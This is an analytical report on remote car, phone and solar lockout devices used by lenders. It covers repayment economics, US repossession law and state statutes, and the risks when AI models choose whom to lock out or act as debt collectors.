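Locking a car is more likely to reduce a borrower's income than locking a solar lamp. Suppose a borrower owes $400 on her car and has $160. She can save $80 a shift, so she can pay in full after three more shifts. If the lender locks the car and she can't get to work without it, she still has only $160 three days later.

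The lock will still work on a borrower who has the money and is putting off paying. It should work better than it does on a solar customer, because a car is worth much more to its owner than a solar system is. Whether locking increases repayment overall depends on a, the share of late borrowers who could pay today. Suppose the lock gets 25 more of every 100 of these borrowers to pay, but stops 50 of every 100 of the others from earning the money they would have paid with. The lender then collects from more people only if 0.25 × a > 0.5 × (1 − a), which means that more than two-thirds of late borrowers must already have the money.

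Waldron and van Swinderen had the same worry about goods that earn an income, such as motorcycle taxis and solar irrigation. By contrast, *Do digital technologies offer a better way to loan people money?* (2024), the publisher's summary of the Ugandan study, uses an income-earning good, a farmer's tractor, to explain how digital collateral works. The lender stops the tractor until the farmer resumes his payments. A lock is most likely to backfire if he needs the tractor for the harvest that will pay the loan.

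Subprime car lenders have reason to worry about this too. They rely more on the borrower's future income and less on the car's resale value than other used-car lenders do, according to research summarized in UCLA Anderson Review.

Nobody appears to have published a trial like the Ugandan one for car loans. The available figures mostly describe how common the devices are and come from people who sell them. Waldron and van Swinderen, for instance, apply the 70% estimate from a device maker's vice president to starter interrupt devices alone. Dealers' reports of better repayment after fitting devices would not show that the devices caused it, because a dealer who buys them may also choose its customers more carefully or phone them more often.

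A lender could test fairly cheaply whether lockouts increase repayment. If every car already has a device, the lender could leave the lock off for a random half of the borrowers who fall behind and compare how much each half repays. The half without lockouts would serve the same purpose as the surprise group, and nobody would lose a loan because of the test.

The trade magazine Auto Dealer Today makes the industry's comparison between lockouts and repossession, using the example of a mother with a sick child. It argues that she can phone the lender to get a locked car working, but not a car the lender has towed.

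That comparison is fair only if the lender would otherwise have taken the car by then. USASF locked cars about eight weeks before it would have ordered a repossession, and during those weeks the borrower would otherwise have had a working car. The industry's argument is much stronger for a lender that waits until it is ready to repossess the car and then offers a lockout instead.

Repossession also works far better for cars than for solar systems. In Uganda, Fenix recovered the system in fewer than 5% of defaults, because customers lived in remote places and used systems were worth little. The Mexican study compares locking a phone with taking it back. For the safest customers, the lock was better if taking back the phone cost more than about $20. For the riskiest, it was better only if that cost more than about $161, or 80% of the phone's $200 value. A lender that pays $400 to recover a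 $6,000 car spends about 7% of the car's value. Phones and cars are too different for these thresholds to transfer directly, but the comparison suggests that ordinary secured loans may be better for high-risk car buyers, who are the most likely to have a starter interrupt device.

There is some evidence that giving car lenders more power increases lending. Gertler and colleagues cite a study of a Brazilian reform that made it easier for lenders to sell repossessed cars. Loans became cheaper and more people got them, though more borrowers also defaulted. The reform increased the amount lenders could recover after a default. A starter interrupt device does this only if it also helps the lender find the car.

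### Credit without a lock

Lenders can also screen borrowers by requiring a deposit. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2026), in *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, found that riskier customers were less likely to accept a loan that required a deposit, and that customers who did accept repaid more than others who looked equally risky on paper. A deposit can do part of what a lock does before the loan begins, and it can't strand anyone later. But it shuts out people with no savings. In Mexico, lower down payments brought in more borrowers but reduced repayment.

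Some lenders make small loans through mobile phones without collateral. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports on a survey of 1,618 people in Nigeria, taken about three months after a lender had approved some of them at random. It found that automatic approval raised people's sense of well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* reports that studies measuring cause and effect have not found clear harm from loans like these, but that the most vulnerable borrowers face more fraud and exploitation. The Nigerian result shows that people can benefit from expensive credit without a lock, if a lender is willing to offer it.

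Lenders can also change what they do after a missed payment. In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues worked with a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa to text borrowers who were 90 to 150 days late. Everyone got the same number of messages. Some messages were plain reminders, some offered to split the debt into four weekly instalments, some explained that people who repaid could borrow again, and some combined the offer with the explanation.

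The instalment plan raised the share of borrowers who made any payment from 16% to 25%, and made borrowers 41% more likely to clear the debt during the program. The promise of future loans had no effect on average. Burlando and colleagues also tracked late borrowers whom they did not contact. Judging by that group, simple reminders could explain up to 69% of the increase in settled debts, and the plan itself explains at least 31%.

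About 80% of the people who repaid in full took another loan from the same lender. Those who had been offered only a plan repaid around 80% of their new loans. Many of these customers had evidently been short of money for a while rather than determined to avoid paying.

Three-quarters of the borrowers offered a plan still paid nothing, so a plan would not be a substitute for on-time payment. The trial can't show whether a plan works better than a lock, because its borrowers were months late and the Ugandan families were at the start of their loans. A lender could combine the two by unlocking the car or phone after the first of four weekly payments, so that a borrower who needs it for work could earn the money for the other three.

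The plans gave people access to credit again but did not otherwise make them measurably better off. The messages about future loans may have increased borrowers' stress, perhaps by reminding them that the lender had cut them off.

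## What does the law let a lender switch off?

Most US states have no statute on remote lockouts, so lenders and judges fall back on Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which was written for in-person repossession. Article 9 is a model text that every state has adopted, some with changes. It covers loans secured by movable property, including cars and phones.

### Default and the right to take the goods

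A borrower who finances a car usually gives the lender a security interest, which is a claim on the car if she defaults. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 9-609*, a typical state version of the key section, lets the lender take the car after default, either through a court or without one if it proceeds "without breach of the peace". The lender must then sell the car in a commercially reasonable way and put the proceeds toward the debt. If the borrower owes $6,000 and the car fetches $4,500 after costs, the lender can usually sue her for the remaining $1,500, called the deficiency.

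Article 9 doesn't define a breach of the peace. In *Vehicle Repossessions and Article 9*, Nehf (2025) writes that judges speak of force, violence or conduct that risks violence, but warns that such definitions are often poor predictors of who will win. Some courts mainly ask whether the repossession agent entered the borrower's property and whether the borrower objected. The Texas Bankers Association's *Repossession Declared Unlawful as Police Officers Became Involved* reports an Illinois case from October 2025 in which a borrower refused to get out of her vehicle until police threatened to remove her by force. The court held the repossession unlawful.

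In many states, a borrower who sees the tow truck can stop it by objecting, and the lender has to come back with a court order. A starter interrupt device removes that opportunity because nobody comes to take the car. *Remote Repossession* (Crootof, 2024) suggests that consumers may have had a right to some "due process and human engagement" before a repossession, and that remote enforcement weakens that right.

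### Is a disabled car a repossessed car?

Section 9-609 mentions disabling only once, in a rule that lets a lender make "equipment" unusable where it stands after default and sell it on the borrower's premises. Equipment generally means business goods, such as a bakery's oven or delivery van, while a car bought mainly for family use counts as consumer goods. The rule suits goods that are expensive to move, because the lender can disable the oven and bring buyers to the bakery. Disabling the oven is a step toward selling it, whereas a car lender usually disables a car to get the borrower to make the next payment.

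In *Automating Repossession* (2022), reprinted in *Remote Control* by Rubenstrunk, Gold and Velaz Rivero (2024), the law professor Juliet Moringiello argues that the uniform text of Article 9 doesn't permit automated disabling in consumer loans. She reasons that the law generally discourages self-help and that the drafters could not have anticipated remote shutoffs.

In 2006, the lawyers Thomas Hudson and Daniel Laudicina defended lockouts whether or not they count as repossession. If a lockout is a repossession, they argued, Article 9 allows it and nobody breaches the peace. If it isn't, it still fits the policy of a law that lets lenders disable equipment. The second argument is weak, since the drafters wrote "equipment" and left out consumer goods. Lenders have a better argument in section 9-601, which gives them the rights in the contract as well as those in the Code, within limits. On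 that view, the borrower authorized the lockout by signing the contract. The dispute is therefore about whether section 9-609 lists everything a lender may do to consumer goods without a court, or whether a contract can add to the list.

Elvy considers the question open. The UCC's sponsors amended the Code for new technology in 2022 and still left it unanswered.

Writers usually cite *Dawson v. J & B Detail, L.L.C.* (2006), a decision of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Wanda Dawson bought a 1996 Mustang for $4,999, with a keypad device. When the device disabled the car, she argued that the dealer had repossessed it without the notices that Ohio's instalment-sales law requires. Judge Arthur Harris disagreed, writing that the dealer had interfered with her use of the car but "did not deprive her of possession of it". The Ohio law also requires the lender to let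 the borrower inspect a repossessed car at reasonable hours, which makes no sense for a car that the borrower still has.

That is weak authority on the wider question, because Harris was interpreting Ohio's instalment-sales law, not Article 9, and on this claim he could only recommend a result to the district court.

The contrary argument relies on constructive possession, meaning legal control without physical custody. Elvy cites a 1990 Georgia appeals court ruling that a creditor had repossessed a car this way. In a Connecticut case from 2000, an accident had presumably left the car immobile, and the court held that the lender didn't have to fetch it. A locked car is just as immobile, and the lender has more control over it than over a wreck because the lender can restart it. But the borrower still has the car outside her home and can get it running again by paying.

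A good deal turns on the answer:

| | If a lockout is a repossession | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Article 9 allows it after default, without breach of the peace | The lender has to rely on the contract |
| What follows | The lender must sell the car in a reasonable way, usually within 90 days if the borrower has paid 60% of the price | The lender has no duty to sell, so the lock can last |
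| Mistakes | Article 9 sets minimum damages for consumer goods | The borrower may have to prove her loss under other laws |

A lender's duty to sell the car may matter more than the rule against breaching the peace. Two Chicago borrowers, Tracey Calhoun and Venancio Orozco, lost their jobs in spring 2020 and fell behind on their payments. They allege that their lender, Overland Bond & Investment, then disabled their cars. The cars sat outside their homes for more than two years while Overland sued the borrowers for thousands of dollars, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago car dealer, lender deactivated cars with 'kill switch'*.

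Suppose a borrower in this position owes $9,000 on a car worth $7,000 when the lock takes effect and $3,000 two years later. She would still owe $2,000 after a prompt sale, but $6,000 after a sale two years later. If the lockout was a repossession, she can argue that the lender waited too long to sell and should lose some or all of its claim. A Tennessee court found a 13-month delay in selling a used car unreasonable. If the lockout wasn't a repossession, she owes the extra $4,000 even though she couldn't drive the car.

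Article 9's minimum damages can also be large. For a car sold on credit, they equal the finance charge plus 10% of the cash price. On a $10,000 car with a $4,000 finance charge, that is $5,000, ten times what the court in the USASF case awarded for each wrongful lockout.

### Why a right to a hearing rarely helps

Margarita Fuentes bought a stove and a stereo on instalments from Firestone in Florida. She stopped paying with about $200 still owing, after a dispute over servicing the stove. Firestone filled in a form at a small claims court, the clerk stamped it, and a deputy sheriff took the stove and stereo the same day. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the state had to offer her a hearing before taking the goods.

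In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a private company doesn't act for the state merely because a statute permits what it does. After a city marshal evicted Shirley Brooks from her apartment in Mount Vernon, New York, the warehouse company Flagg Brothers stored her belongings and later threatened to sell them for unpaid charges. New York's version of the UCC allowed the sale without a hearing. Brooks lost because the Constitution's guarantee of due process restrains only governments. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because he thought the state had given a private firm the power to settle a dispute with its debtor without her consent, and that due process exists to limit such power.

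A lender that disables a car is in the same position as Flagg Brothers. Oddly, a borrower gets a hearing if her lender asks a court for help, but not if it disables the car remotely. Police involvement can change the legal result when an agent comes to repossess a car. Several courts treat an officer's mere presence as a breach of the peace, a rule that the Michigan Law Review note *Law-Enforcement Officers and Self-Help Repossession* criticizes. A lender does not need an officer to send a remote command.

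The result would differ if the government owned the switch. Two weeks before *Flagg Bros.*, in *Memphis Light v. Craft*, the Court held that a city-owned utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cuts them off. A customer has no such constitutional right when a private solar company cuts off her power.

### What states require before a lockout

Elvy identifies six states with statutes on remote disabling, though Colorado's appears to cover only equipment. Connecticut requires the borrower's agreement and advance notice, and restricts lockouts that the lender has reason to know could harm public health. The other four have specific rules for cars:

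| State | Disclosure | Wait after a missed payment | Warning before the lockout | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (buy-here-pay-here dealers only) | Written notice at sale | No separate wait | 5 days on weekly contracts, 10 on others, and a final warning 48 hours before | 24 hours |
| Nevada | Separate written agreement | 30 days | 48 hours | Two 24-hour periods per payment cycle |
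| New Jersey | Written notice in bold type, which the buyer acknowledges | 5 days in default on weekly contracts, 10 on others | 72 hours, by two channels | 48 hours |
| New York | Notice terms in the contract | No separate wait | Registered or certified letter, postmarked 10 days before | None |

FindLaw carries Nevada's text as of January 2025. New Jersey's waiting periods and warning come from Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), and Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes* (2026) still includes the bold-type notice.

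If a monthly payment is due on the 1st, USASF's schedule would disable the car on the 6th. New Jersey's wait would delay that to about the 11th, the notice periods in California and New York to about the 12th, and Nevada's wait to the 31st. Any of these four states' rules would have protected Mary Bolender, who was three days behind when her lender locked her van. The rules would also protect the borrowers Sophia Romero described, if the timing of their wages makes them pay nine days late every month. Weekly contracts give borrowers less time. In New Jersey, a borrower who pays a week late on a weekly contract can find her car locked after five days.

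Nevada's law is the strongest of the four. It requires the contract to treat a lockout as "constructive repossession", which settles in Nevada the question Article 9 leaves open. The lender must give the borrower a toll-free number for someone who can restore the car, can't charge her for the device during the loan, and can't have her waive any of this. Under Public.Law's *NRS 598.9718*, a borrower who wins in court gets at least $1,000, or Article 9's minimum damages if they apply and are higher. But the rules exempt carmakers and their affiliates, so a carmaker's own finance company could lock one of its cars through the built-in software without the 30-day wait.

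Disclosure, which all four states require, probably protects borrowers least. Toni Hampton, an Arkansas borrower who bought a 1988 Chrysler with a keypad device, testified that she had thought the device was meant to protect her from thieves. In Dawson's case, the judge found that most of the dealer's customers didn't understand how their devices worked. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) points out that subprime buyers often have few other ways to borrow, so dealers can add conditions and press them to decide within minutes. Emergency access has a similar weakness. Hampton's device had an emergency code that gave 24 hours of driving, but she testified that nobody had told her about it.

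Some borrowers can't enforce these rules themselves. Legal Action Chicago, the group representing Calhoun and Orozco, lists California, Connecticut, Nevada and New York as states where borrowers can sue. New York's inclusion is doubtful, because a federal appeals court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't sue under the debt-collection section that now contains the lockout rule.

Attempts at an outright ban have failed. The New York State Senate's *S. 2780* (2017) would have fined dealers and lenders up to $5,000 for installing a device, but the state required only notice. A New Jersey bill to stop lenders from making devices a condition of car finance also failed, according to LegiScan's *NJ S712* (2016). Auto Remarketing's *NIADA leads effort to prevent GPS device ban in NJ* credits a dealers' association with preventing a ban there, and the state passed its disclosure and waiting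 rules instead. A 2021 Illinois bill to prohibit lockouts used solely to secure payment didn't become law either. None of Elvy's six states is in the Southeast, where USASF's affiliate had its dealerships.

### Bankruptcy and military service

Filing for bankruptcy triggers the automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting or from taking control of the debtor's property. The debtor in *Hampton v. Yam's Choice Plus Autos, Inc* (2005) was in Chapter 13, in which people repay debts from their income under a court-approved plan, and she was keeping up with her payments. Her dealer still made her phone for codes to keep the car running, which rarely worked for more than two or three weeks, and one night after work she was stranded at a gas station at 12:45 a.m. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas awarded her legal fees plus $2,752.86, almost all of it for rides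 and for a cell phone she had got in case the car left her somewhere unsafe. Judge Audrey Evans held that having a device in the car was not in itself a violation, but that the dealer had to make sure it didn't stop her from driving, for example by mailing her the right code each month.

Dawson won on this point too. Harris compared her device to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* because it would disable the car by itself unless a person intervened. He awarded her $500 for about ten weeks without the car, based on the loan payments for that period, plus legal fees.

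Both rulings are now less secure. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that merely keeping property seized before the bankruptcy doesn't violate the part of the stay that protects the debtor's property. The American College of Bankruptcy notes that the decision overturned a precedent Evans had relied on. A lender that locked a car before the filing can now argue that it is only keeping things as they were. That argument is harder if the device locks the car afterward, as Dawson's did. Harris also relied on a separate ban on acts to collect a debt, which *Fulton* didn't address.

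Under the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, a lender needs a court order to repossess a car from someone in military service who paid a deposit or instalment on it before entering. Whether the lender also needs one to disable the car depends on whether a lockout counts as a repossession.

### What is left of federal enforcement

The CFPB sued USASF under a general federal ban on unfair practices, which does not specifically address starter interrupt devices. The ban remains, but the agency has reduced its oversight. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop most work. An April 2025 memo told them to halve the number of examinations, shift their focus from other lenders back to banks, and leave more to the states.

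In August 2025 the CFPB also asked for comments on examining fewer car lenders. A 2015 rule lets it examine nonbank companies that make at least 10,000 car loans or leases a year, and the lowest new threshold it suggested was 300,000. USASF's affiliate sold its add-on product to about 13,000 customers a year. A lender making that many loans a year would be above the current threshold but far below the suggested one. The CFPB could still sue it, but without examinations it would have to learn of wrongful lockouts from complaints or informants.

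The FTC's Combating Auto Retail Scams Rule would have banned car dealers from making misleading claims about price and financing and from charging for worthless add-ons. A federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required early notice. The FTC could start again, and it can still sue individual dealers for unfair or deceptive practices. The rule set no waiting period before a dealer could disable a car, so striking it down mainly affects how dealers sell cars.

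State attorneys general can enforce the same federal ban on unfair practices against lenders like USASF without waiting for the CFPB. Borrowers can't sue under that ban, but they can sue under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. The act bars companies that enforce other people's security interests from "dispossession or disablement" of property if they have no present right to it or no present intention of taking it. A repossession company that locks a car only to force a payment may therefore break federal law. The act generally doesn't cover dealers that collect their own loans, so Harris recommended rejecting Dawson's claim under it.

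## What changes when an AI system decides whom to cut off?

Nevada's 30-day wait sets the earliest day a lender may lock a car. After that, the lender can choose which late borrowers to lock out, if any. A fixed rule, such as "lock at 30 days past due", treats them all alike, and each borrower can work out when her car will be locked. A model trained on earlier borrowers' records estimates what each person will do with and without a lock. The lender's software can then use those estimates to choose whom to lock out, when, and how much of the product to disable.

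### Two late borrowers

Suppose A and B each owe $300 and are 30 days late. A lockout costs the lender $10 in support calls.

| | Chance of paying without a lock | Chance of paying with a lock | Expected gain | Gain after the $10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | $90 | $80 |
| B | 28% | 30% | $6 | −$4 |

The fixed rule locks both cars. A model that maximizes profit locks only A's, although B is much more likely to default, because a lock would hardly change what B does. This is better for B, who probably has no money and under the fixed rule would lose her car for a $6 gain to the lender.

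It may be worse for A. Some people respond strongly to a lock because they can't manage without the car, and A may skip her rent to find the $300. Suppose she is a home nurse who would lose $1,500 in wages over a month without it. She has a 10% chance of still being unable to pay, so the lock costs her $150 on average, which is more than the lender gains. The model locks her car anyway, because her wages aren't part of what it maximizes. If the lender subtracted 54 cents for every dollar of her expected loss, its $80 gain would become a $1 loss and her car would stay on. Someone would have to choose that figure and find out which borrowers need their cars for work.

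The lender also has to compare the lock with milder steps. If a text message alone would raise A's chance of paying to 85%, the lock adds only five percentage points, or $15. A model that compares locking only with doing nothing would overstate this gain as $90.

Estimates like these need evidence on similar borrowers whom the lender did not lock out. A lender that has always locked borrowers out at 30 days would first have to run a randomized test like the one suggested earlier for car loans.

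### What models have learned about collecting debts

The closest tested parallel is deciding which debtors to phone. Wang, in *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming*, predicts how likely each debtor is to settle, estimates how much value one more call would add, and puts the debtors with the highest added value first. This is the same calculation as for A and B. In a field experiment, the method substantially outperformed the schedule the business had used for years.

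*Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) analyses a randomized test that a Dutch collection agency ran on 7,839 borrowers, starting in June 2020. Staff chose whom to call in one group, and an algorithm chose in the other. The same people made the calls in both groups, so any difference came from the choice of whom to call. The algorithm's group repaid more and received fewer calls.

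Part of the algorithm's advantage came from patterns in the notes collectors typed about earlier contacts, which makes its decisions difficult to challenge. A borrower can dispute a record that she is 30 days late by showing a receipt, but she probably doesn't know that a collector once wrote that she sounded evasive. Even an explanation such as "your notes resembled those of people who respond to pressure" would give her little to disprove.

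Learned policies can also be gentler. In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used detailed records of small loans to work out the best sequence of collection steps. The harsh steps included telling a borrower's social contacts about the debt. The learned policies used such steps 49% less often when the researchers optimized for each instalment and 60% less often when they optimized for the whole loan. But the milder approach worked best for borrowers with good socio-economic backgrounds, while the original intense strategy recovered more from the others. A lender that followed these results would treat poorer borrowers more harshly than better-off ones, even if no one intended it.

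Differences like this can follow race or sex even when the model has no data on either. Suppose a model locks out 30% of late borrowers in one postcode and 10% in another. If 70% of late borrowers in one ethnic group and 20% in a second live in the first postcode, and the rest live in the other, the lender locks out 24% of the first group and 14% of the second, because postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. US credit-discrimination rules cover collection as well as lending, so a lender can't assume that deleting the race column is enough. It has to compare lockout rates between groups, but it may not have the data to do so.

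### Can an AI caller persuade people to pay?

The largest experiments on AI debt collectors come from a Chinese online lender whose loans had no collateral. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 22 million overdue cases from 2021 and 2022. The AI caller had an obviously synthetic voice. It sorted each borrower's answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script, so it was much simpler than today's language models.

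The lender's practices allowed two comparisons between AI and human callers. The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the AI permanently, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day. Debts just below and just above that threshold were otherwise similar. In a randomized test on larger debts, people made all the calls for one half, while the AI handled the other half until day 5 and then people took over.

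| Days past due | Shortfall on small debts left to the AI | Shortfall on larger debts that the AI called first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 360 | About 5 points | 0.7 points |

The shortfall is the gap in money collected, as a share of the overdue amount and adjusted for how early the money arrived. In the randomized test, it peaked at 12 percentage points on day 5. Most of it disappeared once people took over, but 0.7 points remained. Borrowers whom the AI called first were also one to two points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

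In the first call that each borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than human callers to get a promise to pay, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. The human callers also phoned more often, but Choi and colleagues estimate that this explains only a small part of the gap. They suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding.

This is less reassuring for borrowers than it looks, because the script made no allowance for hardship. The AI might suggest that someone short of money borrow from family or friends, and the longest extension it would accept was until the end of the day.

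The AI's record of promises would matter a great deal to a lender with a kill switch. USASF, for example, was supposed to spare borrowers who had promised to pay. A research assistant read 200 transcripts without knowing how the AI had classified them. She found no promise in 16 of the 100 calls that the AI had marked as containing one, and found a promise in 5 of the 100 that it had marked as containing none. At those rates, the system would miss promises from about 28 borrowers in every 1,000 answered calls, and a lockout rule that relied on the record could cut those borrowers off.

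Language models have a different weakness. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that they tended to concede too much. *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 older models on simulated debtors based on 1,000 real conversations, and most proposed plans that the debtor could afford but that recovered too little for the creditor. Yang, Tang and colleagues then trained their own model, rewarding it for terms that favored the creditor and for how satisfied the debtor seemed with the conversation. The reward did not include whether the debtor could afford the plan, although they measured that afterward. A polite agent trained this way could still talk someone into payments she can't keep up, and on a financed car the missed payment would lead to a lockout.

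People's reactions to such calls are less clear-cut. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) asked 3,514 people in Europe to read a phone call between a debtor and either a person or an AI assistant. The predicted share who considered the call fair was 90% for the human and 87% for the AI, but 19% of readers would have felt stigmatized by the human call, compared with 11% for the AI call. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt collector. Readers had no debt at stake, and both calls ended in an agreed instalment plan, so the study doesn't show how people react when the AI refuses.

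### One mistake across a whole portfolio

In the earlier example of a servicer that wrongly locked 100 cars a month, the errors fell at random, so few borrowers would be wrongly locked out more than once. A model's errors usually aren't random. If it misclassifies people who are paid irregularly, it may lock out the same 100 borrowers every month, or 48 times each over a four-year loan. The total number of wrongful lockouts is the same, but these borrowers can hardly use their cars.

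Testing may not catch such an error. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai debt-collection agent that can speak only sentences the client has approved. Its instructions, training examples and tests all come from a single rule document. Training raised the number of test scenarios it passed from 15 to 40 out of 43. The researchers then audited the rule document and found 11 defects, three of which the tests could not detect because they came from the same document. In a representative set of rules, software could check only 8 of 35 constraints.

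A human collector who misunderstands a rule mishandles only her own accounts, and a colleague may notice. If a lender runs one model on every account, the same mistake can affect all of them, so the lender needs a check written separately from the model's instructions.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Lenders often answer such worries by having a person review the model's recommendation before a borrower is cut off. The reviewer may simply approve whatever the software recommends, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a file. Cigna disputed the account. Its software matched treatments to diagnoses instead of learning from data, but a reviewer could approve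 an AI system's recommendations just as quickly.

A reviewer at a lender has an extra reason to defer to the model. If she overrules it and the borrower doesn't pay, her manager can see the loss, but the lender's accounts won't show that a nurse lost her job because of a lockout the reviewer approved.

Human judgment can improve decisions when people really use it. In a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that timely completion fell by 5 percentage points when an algorithm rather than managers assigned cases. The Dutch algorithm did better than the staff, though, so neither people nor software always choose better. A lender could find out which chooses better by having reviewers judge a sample of cases before they see the model's answer, as the research assistant did with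 the Chinese transcripts.

### What companies use in 2026

Most documented uses involve talking to borrowers. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) describes lenders using AI to arrange payments within their own rules and to help borrowers choose a hardship program, with staff reviewing cases where the terms are still too high. Zulovich's *3 primary capabilities of PayNearMe’s AI Servicing and Collections Agent* (2026), written for the car-finance trade, reports that the payments company PayNearMe was promoting an AI agent for loan servicing and collections in October. According to the project page *Who Tala lends to*, the lender Tala has used AI reminder calls in Mexico to reach more than 800,000 customers shortly before their payments fall due. The US collector TrueAccord already relies on machine learning and argues in *Is the Best Debt Collector an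 Algorithm?* (2026) that algorithms have natural advantages over human agents, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the service.

These uses can still affect who gets locked out. If an AI agent offers a payment plan to one borrower but not another, an ordinary fixed rule will lock out the second borrower when she misses the due date.

The nearest insurers come to a lockout is cancelling a policy or refusing a claim. In a survey that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners published in 2022, 88% of US private car insurers used AI or machine learning, or planned to use or explore it. That figure covers everything from marketing to fraud checks, so it doesn't measure how many let a model decide whom to drop.

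Colorado has begun to regulate decisions on existing loans. The state's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also set out when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review.

### Ford's self-repossessing car

Ford's plan for a car that helps repossess itself never got beyond a patent application. The company filed it on August 20, 2021 (Hardman, 2023, *Dude, Where's My (Self-Driving) Car?*), and the US patent office published it on February 23, 2023.

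Rossmann Group wiki's *Ford repossession patent* quotes the sequence of restrictions that the application describes for a borrower who ignores messages about a late payment. The lender's computer first disables conveniences such as cruise control, power seats and the radio, perhaps for a few days. Next it disables the air conditioning, the key fob and the automatic door locks. It can also play an unpleasant sound whenever the borrower is in the car. Finally, it can lock the borrower out or disable primary parts, which include the engine, the steering wheel and the brakes. A milder version locks the car only at weekends, so that the borrower can still drive to work, or allows limited use near home. Fox Business' *Ford seeks to patent technology to lock out drivers who are late* reports that the application also makes an exception to the lockout for emergencies.

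A self-driving car could then drive itself to a repossession lot. If its market value was below a set threshold, the computer could send it to a junkyard instead. If that valuation was wrong, the borrower could not get her car back, whereas a mistaken radio shutoff can be reversed.

Ford's application describes a fixed rule with many steps that follow a timetable. A learned model could instead choose the step for each borrower. For example, it might turn off a parent's air conditioning in July because that prompts the fastest payment, without accounting for the effect on a child in the back seat.

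Ford told Snopes that it had no plans to deploy the system. An editor's note in FI Showroom's *Ford Files for Repossession-Tech Patent* (2023) says that on August 23 the company announced it was no longer pursuing the application or the idea. Ford stopped answering the patent office, which marked the application as abandoned on October 20, 2023, according to The Record's *Ford drops attempt to patent tech*.

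Schwartz (2025), in *Transformers*, argues that self-repossessing cars could prevent violent confrontations between borrowers and repossession agents, and could widen access to credit by making recovery cheaper. Recovering a car can cost thousands of dollars in agents' fees, towing and storage. But he also expects more wrongful repossessions and more predatory subprime loans. The USASF figures support the worry about wrongful repossessions, because the company made far more mistakes with the cheap remedy than with the expensive one.

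Crootof accepts that remote repossession would avoid the dangers of sending an agent, but identifies new ones. The car could injure its owner or damage the owner's property, for instance by pulling away while it is being unloaded. It could also hit a stranger on the way to the lot, and it isn't obvious who would be responsible, because the lender sent the command, the carmaker wrote the driving software, and the borrower may still own the car. She also worries that consumers would lose unwritten protections that the old process gave them, including freedom from intrusion and from the foreseeable harms of remote interference.

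Some of that protection was time, because companies usually waited for two or three consecutive missed payments before repossessing, as Crootof writes in *Introducing the Internet of Torts*. In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), she proposes wider civil liability for companies whose remote interference causes injury or damage. If A could recover her lost wages from a lender that wrongly locked her car, the lender would factor in the expected cost of such claims even if nobody there had chosen to consider her hardship.

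## When is a private lockout legitimate?

A lender can obey Nevada's 30-day wait and still treat a borrower badly, so obeying the law isn't enough to make a lockout legitimate. A lockout is legitimate if the lender could justify its power over the car, phone or lights to the borrower, even when using that power leaves her worse off.

### The argument for the switch

The economist Hal Varian, who worked for Google, argues in *Computer Mediated Transactions* (2010) that a computer in the middle of a deal can record things neither side could check before, so people can write contracts about them. His example is a rental company that can't see how fast its customers drive. Suppose speeding adds $10 a day to the company's insurance costs, and a customer would give it up for $4. If the company puts a transmitter in the trunk and cuts the fee by $7 for drivers who keep to the limit, each side gains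 $3. But a customer who values speeding at $15 loses if every rental car has a transmitter, and Varian concedes in a footnote that such people may be worse off. His examples of the new contracts include those that use starter interrupt devices.

In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, the lawyer Max Raskin (2017) applies similar reasoning to car loans. He treats the starter interrupt device as the archetype of a smart contract, and automated enforcement as self-help that happens in advance. He argues that slow enforcement has costs too, and that people who keep their contracts bear some of them. For example, a long eviction process raises costs for tenants who pay their rent.

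The car-finance industry adds a claim about what borrowers gain. Hudson (2006), in *The "Consumer Wins" Argument For Starter Interrupt Devices*, writes that a car often decides whether someone has a job, or a good job across town instead of a worse one on the bus route. Together, these arguments give a case with four premises:

1. The borrower agreed to the device.
2. A lockout is milder than repossession.
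3. The lender can reverse it.
4. The device opens credit to people whom lenders would otherwise refuse.

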